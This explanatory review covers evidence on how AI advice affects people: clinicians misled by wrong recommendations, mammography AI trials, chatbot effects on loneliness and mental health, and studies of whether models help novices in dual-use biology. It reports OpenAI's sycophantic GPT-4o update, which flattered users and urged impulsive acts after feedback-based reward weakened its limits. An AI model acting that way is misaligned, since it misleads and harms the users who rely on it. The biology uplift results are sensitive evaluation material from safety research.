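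Doctors offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors had no effect on the three cases without them, they lowered scores on the cases that contained them by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The drop was therefore probably larger among doctors who read a wrong recommendation.

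The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors with bad advice did worse than they would have done unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy well below its starting level. The Pakistani trial also had no untrained doctors, as Sánchez notes, so the course may have helped even though it was not enough to protect these doctors.

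Experience offers partial protection. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The share of correct ratings after right advice is *a* in the formula, and the share after wrong advice is *r* × *c*, so it is possible to work out how the same radiologists would do with an AI of any accuracy:

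| Radiologists | Correct after right advice | Correct after wrong advice | Overall, if 70% of advice is right | Overall, if 95% of advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 77% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 78% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 80% |

The most and least experienced groups are about ten points apart with the less accurate AI and less than four points apart with the more accurate one, but the inexperienced radiologists still recover from less than half as many errors. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy could easily miss this difference in error recovery. The calculation assumes that reliance stays the same as the AI improves. The experiment had an unrealistically high error rate and no consequences for patients, so the exact percentages may not apply in a clinic.

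A model can also mislead people when it fails to flag a problem. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

Explanations do not reliably protect people from a model's bad advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), doctors often kept their answers or gave worse ones after seeing a biased response from a model, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. Wrong advice can also mislead doctors when they think it comes from a person. Sánchez cites an experiment that gave doctors the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount.

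### Mammography software that disappointed

Mammography has the longest record of research tracking how AI advice affects patients. In the early 2000s, many clinics adopted computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for a radiologist to look at again. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested it with 19 radiologists, who read 120 mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancers screening had missed. Radiologists identified the cancer in 42% of readings with the software and 32% without it. They also recalled 24% of the women without cancer when using the software, compared with 17% without it.

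This trade looks more reasonable in the test set, where a quarter of the women have cancer, than in actual screening, where only about 5 in 1,000 do. If the same changes applied in screening, then for every 2,000 women the software would find one extra cancer and cause about 140 extra false alarms. In the test, the software marked something on 82% of the cancer-free mammograms, so most of a radiologist's work with it was rejecting wrong advice.

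A study led by Joshua Fenton then examined the effect of computer-aided detection software in practice, using 429,345 mammograms from 43 US facilities, seven of which introduced the software during the study. According to NEJM Clinician, specificity at those seven fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 women without breast cancer. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* reports that biopsies rose by about 20% while the cancer detection rate did not change.

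Other researchers disputed the finding. The seven facilities had not adopted the software at random, and something else about them may have changed. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a study, led by a radiologist named Gromet, in which the software helped a single reader find more cancers with only a small increase in recalls. In a randomized trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, researchers concluded that one reader with the software could be an alternative to two. The software's value therefore seems to have depended on how clinics used it and what it replaced. The reader study could not settle this, because it measured how the marks affected people who knew they were in a test, reading a set of unusually difficult cancers.

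The gap between tests and practice persists with newer AI. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review in which AI clearly outperformed radiologists in reader studies, scoring 0.87 against 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When researchers compared AI with radiologists' original readings of consecutive screening patients, AI and the radiologists performed about equally.

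### A trial that changed the workflow

The most successful trial so far, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), used AI differently. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that procedure or to one in which an AI first scored each mammogram for risk but people still decided which women to recall. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images, and the AI also marked suspicious findings for them.

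The final results appeared in 2026, after two years of follow-up. Sánchez gives the figures with their confidence intervals:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
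| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. Screening found 29% more cancers without more false alarms, which computer-aided detection had failed to do in Fenton's study.

Cancers that appear between screenings are a more meaningful measure, because they include the ones that screening missed. There were 82 with AI and 93 without. Lund University describes this as fewer missed cancers, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction. But the difference could easily be luck, since the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial did meet its aim of showing that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure.

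The sensitivity figures also need care because they imply that doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group over the whole period and 355 in the other, although randomly assigned groups should have had similar numbers. Most of the additional 65 were presumably cancers that would otherwise have been found later, and some might never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). Finding a cancer early can save a life, but the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. The number of cancers found is a surrogate outcome, an easier measure that stands in for the one patients care about.

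MASAI tested the risk scores and the marks together, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from each. The risk scores do avoid one of the problems in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, because a radiologist does not have to weigh a score that only determines how many people look at the image. The ScreenTrustCAD study avoided the same problem in another way. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

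AI has also done well in colonoscopy, where it points out possible polyps during the examination. In a randomized trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without. The increase came mostly from small adenomas, and the trial did not follow patients to see who developed cancer.

AI has helped more with these tasks than with diagnosis from written cases. Sánchez suggests this is because a doctor can check a marked spot at a glance, while checking a proposed diagnosis takes about as much thought as making one. This explanation is plausible, but no trial has tested it directly.

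### Human review as a safeguard

Companies often respond to concerns about AI errors by promising that a person will review the output. This review protects people only to the extent that *r*, the chance that the reviewer rejects a wrong output, is high.

A company can't work out *r* from approval rates. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful, and a reviewer blocks 100. The reviewer may have blocked all the harmful outputs or none of them. The company can measure *r* by slipping known errors into the outputs, as the researchers in Pakistan did, and counting how many the reviewer catches.

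A reviewer's unaided performance is also a poor guide to how many of an AI's errors they will catch, because seeing the AI's output can change their judgment. Suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers. In the eye-tracking study, readers working alone missed 29% of the cancers the AI had missed, so a hospital might expect 2.9% of all cancers to slip past both. But readers who could see the AI's marks missed 61%, which would leave 6.1% undetected. The study is too small to give a reliable rate, but whatever the exact numbers, the hospital would be wrong to assume that the AI and the reader fail independently.

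Reviewers can catch a model's errors when they have the expertise and the means to check its output. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), general cardiologists used AMIE, a medical model from Google, and reported that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, meaning made-up information. They usually noticed these, and their assessments with AMIE contained fewer errors overall. Because the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, it excludes any hallucinations they missed. They often described the ones they spotted as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex or a heart-scan finding that the file did not explicitly state. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

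Some failures are invisible to any individual reviewer. Hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time, as Sánchez points out, so they could not have worked out those rates from their own experience.

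### Whether better models should work alone

If people reject more right answers than they correct wrong ones, it may seem best to remove them from the decision, and the case for doing so grows as models improve. With the rejection and correction rates from the first example, a person working with a 99% accurate model would have to accept 99.8% of its right advice to avoid making things worse. GPT-4's score of 92%, against the doctors' 76%, also supports removing people. Some systems already work alone. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which an AI screened for eye disease without a specialist checking its readings. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, which met the targets set in advance with the US regulator.

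Goh and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion from their trial. Doctors had selected and summarized the cases, so GPT-4 did not have to examine or question a patient. Its 92% is an estimate of *p* for well-prepared cases, and *p* could be much lower for a patient who has just walked in. The cardiology researchers also say it is too early to use such models without a doctor, because of the hallucinations.

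People may also have information that the model lacks. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists were more accurate when they had the clinical history, which the AI couldn't access. This advantage exists partly because of privacy law and logistics, and it will shrink if hospitals give their models the full record.

The choice can vary from case to case. Suppose a model is confident about 70% of cases and right on 98% of those. On the other 30%, it is right 70% of the time and a doctor is right 80% of the time. The model alone would be right on 89.6% of all cases, and having the doctor decide the cases where the model was unsure would raise that to 92.6%. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division of cases for their radiologists, taking into account the cost of the radiologists' time. They found that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does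 not see its prediction. Only a few should go to a radiologist with AI assistance, though that number would rise considerably if radiologists learned to combine the AI's prediction with their own information correctly.

This is a simulation based on experimental data. No hospital adopted the approach in the study, so it hasn't been shown to work on patients. In MASAI, the closest real example, a radiologist still read every mammogram. The 2026 evidence is therefore good support for changing which cases people review and what they see when they review them, but weaker support for removing people altogether.

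Dividing up the cases also depends on the model flagging the ones it is likely to get wrong. Nobody will catch its confident mistakes on cases that only it reads, so a hospital would still need specialists to check a random sample of those cases. For much of the advice that people get from chatbots, the person can't be removed, because a patient told to go to the emergency department still has to decide whether to go.

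## Effects that appear over weeks of use

Most experiments on AI advice score one decision at a time, usually within an hour or two. But many people talk to a chatbot every day, and some possible harms, such as loneliness or emotional dependence on it, would take weeks to develop. A test of single replies cannot detect these harms, because each reply may slightly change the user and so change what they write next.

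### How small effects build up

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that a friend hasn't answered her message and that she is probably annoying. An over-agreeable model replies that her feelings are valid and that she deserves friends who make an effort. Most graders would pass that reply. But she is now a little surer that her friend doesn't care, and she cancels their dinner on Friday. A few days later she writes that nobody has been in touch all week. This is partly because she canceled, but the model has only her account, and it agrees that people have let her down. By the third week she is asking whether to end the friendship, and the model supports that too.

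Over weeks of use, a model's replies can influence what a user writes to it. An evaluator who tests the user's first message sees a harmless reply. Testing a message from the third week can show whether the model gives bad advice, but the evaluator can't tell that the model's earlier replies helped to produce that message. The user might never have written it if the model had been less agreeable.

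Suppose each conversation with one model raises a user's worry by 5%, and each conversation with another lowers it by 5%. The difference is barely noticeable after one conversation. After 28 daily conversations, worry has almost quadrupled with the first model and fallen by about three quarters with the second.

Real worries rarely compound like this, because friends, sleep and work affect them too. If those influences reduce the woman's worry by 6% a day, after four weeks with the first model she will be about 30% less worried than when she began. She may well credit the chatbot, although without it her worry would have fallen by more than 80%. Researchers could detect the harm only by comparing her with similar people who don't use the model.

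### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a sycophantic update to GPT-4o that the company withdrew within days. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

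Before the update's full release, the automated tests "generally looked good", and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

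The A/B test involved real people, so testing the model alone was not the only cause of the failure. The test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage patterns, and flattery can improve all of these. OpenAI had also added the thumbs ratings to the model's training as a reward, so the test partly measured something OpenAI had just trained the model to do. OpenAI believes the added reward helped weaken the main one, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on OpenAI's user forum, the company admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

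The update was in use for only a few days, and OpenAI's account gives no figures for its effect on users. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on longer use, from five experiments with 3,075 participants. In one, people talked to a sycophantic AI over three weeks. By the end they were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. That would keep the loop going, since someone who finds friends less rewarding has more reason to return to the chatbot. Most participants who could choose between styles of reply preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better, so an A/B test based on preferences would have favored it too.

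### Chatbot use and loneliness

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. Because every group used the chatbot, the holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

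People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, and a bad month could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to use the chatbot.

The first version of the paper also reported that, after adjustment for daily use, people in the voice groups were less lonely than those in the text group. But the voices had led people to talk for longer. Six minutes a day was about average with the expressive voice but unusually high for text, so the adjusted comparison matched typical users of that voice with unusually keen text users. A later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no main effects of the assigned conditions. Average use was only about five minutes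 a day, so the trial is weak evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

Between May and July 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). A browser extension blocked the assistants' websites and detected ChatGPT messages sent from any device.

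Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The 95% confidence interval, estimated from the p-value of 0.028, is roughly 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be close to zero. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16. The 14-day group also saw people in person more often (0.18) and felt more supported (0.10), but their emotional state and broader well-being did not detectably change.

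These participants mainly used ChatGPT for practical help rather than companionship. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3% of the topics in the conversations they shared. During the break, some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead. When a chatbot supplies a good recipe, the user may have no reason to call their mother for one, and a test of the chatbot's replies would not detect this, however long the test conversation. This explanation is tentative, because only 7.7% of the 14-day group's written answers mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, and 42% described little or no change in their social lives.

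The trial has several weaknesses. Participants knew what they were giving up and reported their own loneliness. Those in the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus, while the others could earn $5.71. About 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the one-day group did not complete the final survey, and 19% of those who stayed in the 14-day group broke the rules at least once. Zhao and colleagues also departed from their planned statistical model, though a model closer to the plan gave similar results. They recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded the most attached users. Stopping after months of use is also different from never having started, so the result doesn't measure how much lonelier ChatGPT had made people.

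### Trials of chatbots designed to help

A much longer trial found no detectable effect on mental health. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that Norell and colleagues randomly assigned 400 people who were pregnant or had a young baby, half to Rosie, a chatbot about maternal health, and half to a monthly children's book club. After 12 months, the chatbot group scored 0.10 points higher on a 21-point anxiety scale (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.96) and 0.23 points lower on a 27-point depression scale (−1.05 to 0.59). An average change of much more than one point in either direction is therefore unlikely. Because median scores at the start were only 2 for anxiety and 3 for depression, they had little room to improve but plenty of room to worsen, so the trial is stronger evidence against harm than against benefit.

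Among participants who were pregnant when they joined, the chatbot group reported 40% more complications, with a confidence interval from 2% to 92%. The difference could be due to chance, or the chatbot may have made people more aware of their symptoms. All outcomes were self-reported, and a chatbot can change what people report without changing their health.

The trial also shows that comparisons between heavy and light users can be misleading. Within the chatbot group, more engaged users scored 1.63 points higher for anxiety, yet random assignment to the chatbot made a difference of only 0.10 points. Anxious parents probably ask more questions. Loneliness could likewise have led to heavier use in the study by Fang and colleagues.

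Before-and-after comparisons can mislead in the other direction. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* reports a three-month pilot of a Spanish version. Anxiety fell by a statistically significant 2.0 points among the 15 mothers who used the chatbot, but it also fell by 1.5 points among the 13 in the book club.

Chatbots may do more for people who start out with serious symptoms. Gallagher contrasts the Rosie trial with one of Therabot, a chatbot built for mental health treatment:

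| | Therabot | Rosie |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 210 adults with significant symptoms | 400 pregnant people and new parents, mostly with few symptoms |
| Period of use | 4 weeks | 12 months |
| Comparison group | Waiting list | Monthly book club and optional contact with staff |
| Extra fall in depression score | 3.5 points at 4 weeks, 3.7 at 8 weeks | 0.23 points at 12 months |

The Therabot group's depression scores fell by 6.1 points in the first four weeks, but the waiting-list group's fell by 2.6, so over 40% of the improvement might have happened without Therabot. A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, because the people on it know they are getting nothing. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), clinicians monitored the participants, and the public cannot download Therabot.

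SmarterArticles also describes a meta-analysis of 39 randomized trials, in which chatbots reduced depression by 0.31 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. Both effects are small, but about three times the size of the loneliness effect that Zhao and colleagues measured. Thirty-five of the trials had a high risk of bias, and the depression results suggested that some unfavorable trials went unpublished. The benefits may also fade, since a 2024 study found no substantial effects on depression or anxiety at a three-month follow-up.

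One recent trial compared a conversational AI with face-to-face group therapy as well as a waiting list, assigning distressed university students to one of the three for 12 weeks. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that the AI group ended with lower anxiety than the therapy group. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that the investigators still see such systems mainly as an addition to care or an early step.

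None of these averages rules out severe harm to a few people. If a chatbot pushed one user in a thousand into a crisis, a trial with 200 people in the chatbot group would have only an 18% chance of including one of them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At the same rate, 500,000 of them would be pushed into a crisis.

### Scoring models on human impact

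Trials that last months are too slow for a company that updates its model every few weeks. In October 2026, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues released ImpactBench, a set of simulated conversations, to try to get answers sooner. They turned expert proposals and existing tests into 809 yes-or-no questions about a model's behavior. Some are about whether the model does something helpful, such as encouraging human relationships, and others are about whether it avoids something harmful, such as encouraging excessive use.

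Each question has three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. A simulated user talks to the model for six turns and tries to make it fail. In one scenario, a learner who can't choose between a design course and a programming course presses the model to decide, then mentions that the enrollment deadline is close. The model passes if it still invites the learner to weigh the options. Overall, models showed the desirable behavior in 68.7% of tests and avoided the harmful behavior in 53.1%, though ordinary users rarely try to make a model fail in this way.

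Archiwaranguprok and colleagues checked whether the questions matched their sources, whether the conversations were plausible and whether the language-model judge gave consistent verdicts. In 83.3% of the cases experts reviewed, most of them agreed with the judge. None of the checks they list compares a model's score with outcomes measured in its users, although they write that evaluation should "ultimately" connect the two. It is therefore still unknown whether people who use a high-scoring model end up less lonely or better at making decisions.

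A six-turn test can catch a model that gives in to pressure, and would probably have exposed the problem with the GPT-4o update. But it is too short to simulate a user who cancels plans and loses touch with a friend over three weeks. If chatbots make people lonelier mainly by answering questions they would otherwise have asked someone they know, the conversation itself may contain nothing for the judge to penalize.

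Researchers could check the scores by randomly assigning people to use either a high-scoring or a low-scoring model for several weeks and comparing how the two groups fare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, they would need about 1,600 people per model, or fewer if they also measured everyone at the start.

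## Whether models help novices do dangerous biology

A high score on a biology test can be a warning, because some of the knowledge that researchers need to study viruses would also help someone make a weapon. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties. Luca Righetti, writing for METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, says that companies had until then been able to cite scores below the experts' as evidence of low risk. Scores above the experts' can't be used that way, but they also don't show what a novice would achieve with a model's help.

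### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this question in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off.

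Participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials and set the goals, but gave no instructions for reaching them. Three of the five tasks, called "core" tasks, together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus that participants produced cannot reproduce on its own.

The comparison was cleaner than in most studies of uplift. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search results, and only four of its members reported occasional use of AI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task:

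| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance. Four people with models completed all three core tasks, and five people without models did. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models' effect could therefore be anything from cutting the rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

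### Why so few completions leave the answer open

If two more people with models had finished, their group's completion rate would have been 7.8%, compared with 6.6% for the other group. Active Site explains that a participant had to succeed at every core task to finish, so the completion rate could not exceed the success rate on the hardest task, which fewer than one in five people completed.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Given the 6.6% rate in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. A tripling of the odds would have raised it to about 17%, and the trial would have missed that about a quarter of the time. The result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence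 against a moderate one.

The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They estimated that access to the AI models makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 12% of novices succeed at a task without AI models, about 17% would succeed with them, with a plausible range of 9% to 31%. The researchers put the probability that the AI models helped at all at about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

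There were other signs of a modest benefit. People with models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier than people without them, and a larger share of them reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The results for the steps are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so the 22 comparisons largely repeat one another.

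Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think the models helped them less, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Many laboratory skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Biologists call such skills tacit knowledge, and many had expected the lack of it to be the main obstacle for novices.

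An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also compared a model plus the internet with the internet alone, using ChatGPT o1 and a common laboratory procedure. The pilot was too small to give a statistically significant result.

### What forecasters had expected

Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict them. Thirty were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. These are the median predictions for completing all three core tasks:

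| | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists' predictions were furthest from the actual rates, mainly because they overestimated the novices, but the ratio between their two predictions was close to the pooled estimate of 1.42. The superforecasters better understood how hard the work was, but expected more from the models. There were only 17 virologists, so the differences between the groups could partly be chance.

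Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Sixty-five forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results, and their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty did not change their answer, and nine raised it.

When the forecasters imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The estimate rose by less than the fivefold difference in success, presumably because an attacker faces other obstacles and many outbreaks would not involve a novice with a chatbot. The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. After seeing the 2025 data, they predicted that 7% of the group with models would complete the core tasks in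 a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030.

### Wrong advice at a step that needed no laboratory skill

Those predictions may be too low, because mistakes by the models caused some of the failures in 2025. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND. The researchers went through the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks, focusing on the DNA assembly task, in which people with models had done slightly worse.

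Before assembling anything, participants had to choose the right materials from a set. They could do this entirely on a computer, so it should have suited the models well. In the original data, 56 of the 77 people with models requested the right materials, but only 12 completed the task, which made it look as though the other 44 knew what to use but lacked the skill to use it.

Many of the 56 had in fact requested several materials, of which only some were right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recoded the step according to what each person had used in their last attempt:

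| People with access to models | Number |
|---|---|
| In the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Requested the right materials, by the original coding | 56 |
| Used the right materials | 33 |
| Used the right materials and the right method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Counting only the people who made the right choices therefore raises the success rate from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). The true rate for the whole group might be lower, because people who choose the wrong materials may also be worse at laboratory work. Optimistically, if all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. That is 32% of the group with models, compared with 18% of the internet group.

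Better advice on this step alone would still not have changed the main outcome much. Only 18% of people with models produced a virus, so at most 18% could have completed all three core tasks unless they also got better at producing one. Lack of tacit knowledge was probably still a serious obstacle, but the original coding overstated it.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial. The 2025 models also handled poorly written prompts much worse than the 2026 models, a weakness that benchmarks with complete, expert-written questions would tend to hide. Both findings are reasons to expect more uplift if the trial were repeated, but only a new trial can show how much the better advice would help novices in the laboratory.

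### Large gains on a computer

Novices gained much more from models when the whole task was on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They again compared the internet alone with the internet plus models, which were of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

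With models, average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or to about three and a half times its earlier level. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, the benchmark on which o3 had outscored most experts, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them. Experts who could use the internet but no models scored 22%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10% without models and 41% with them, while experts scored 31%. Experts outscored novices with models only in general molecular biology, by 33% to 25%.

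Models often scored even higher on their own than novices did with their help. In molecular biology, the models alone scored 49%, almost twice the score of the novices who could consult them. Those novices could have scored much higher by copying a good model's answers. Like the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, they may have given good advice too little weight. About 83% of participants tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models.

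The evidence comes from few people. Ten participants without a science background answered all the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47, with scientific training and programming experience, mostly did one long computing task each. The gains were large and appeared in seven of the eight sets, which makes the direction of the effect convincing, but its exact size could well differ among other novices.

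Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants with access to models did not indicate any difficulty with the safeguards. This doesn't show that nine out of ten people could get help with a weapon, because some may have had difficulty without mentioning it, and the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

### The test on which access did not help

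In the eighth set, a long virology design problem, people without models scored 58% and people with them scored 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had given every participant the published paper that describes the method behind the problem. The control group therefore already had the document that would otherwise have been hardest to find, and the task was to read it rather than search for it.

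The models were not given the paper, so participants who relied on them may have been using a less informative source than the one they already had. Some models also refused to help, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for human participants. Given these problems, the result does not show that models are useless for virology design. But a model that saves a novice weeks of searching does not save that time for someone who already has the right paper.

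A similar difference in starting points complicates any comparison with the laboratory trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies. An uplift factor of 3.5 on a screen and one of 1.4 in a laboratory measure different things, because a model's text can be the final answer to a written question, but in a laboratory somebody still has to act on it.

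Even the computer-based parts of the two studies gave different results. In one DNA design task in Zhang and colleagues' study, scores rose from 17% to 78% with models. In the laboratory trial, 27 of the 60 people who got as far as requesting materials used the wrong pieces of DNA, although they had similar models. The tasks differed, and the people in the design task could program. Another likely reason is that the design task was well defined, while the novices in the laboratory had to work out for themselves what to ask.

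### Written plans and newer models

Letting participants carry out an attack would be unethical, so some researchers have them write plans, which experts then grade. An early RAND trial with models from 2023 found no significant difference in viability between the plans of teams with a model and those of teams without one.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues tested a pre-release model with 527 non-experts in a much larger study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which appeared in July 2026. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some participants planned with a search engine, some with the model, and some first with a search engine and then again with the model. The experts who graded the plans did not know which ones were made with the model.

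In biology, the experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 19% of cases, above the study's warning threshold of 10%. Yet people with the model did not write materially better biological plans than people with a search engine. The ratings exceeded the threshold in all four fields, but the researchers found material uplift only in the radiological one. A test of the model's instruction alone would therefore have flagged three fields in which the comparison between groups found no material uplift.

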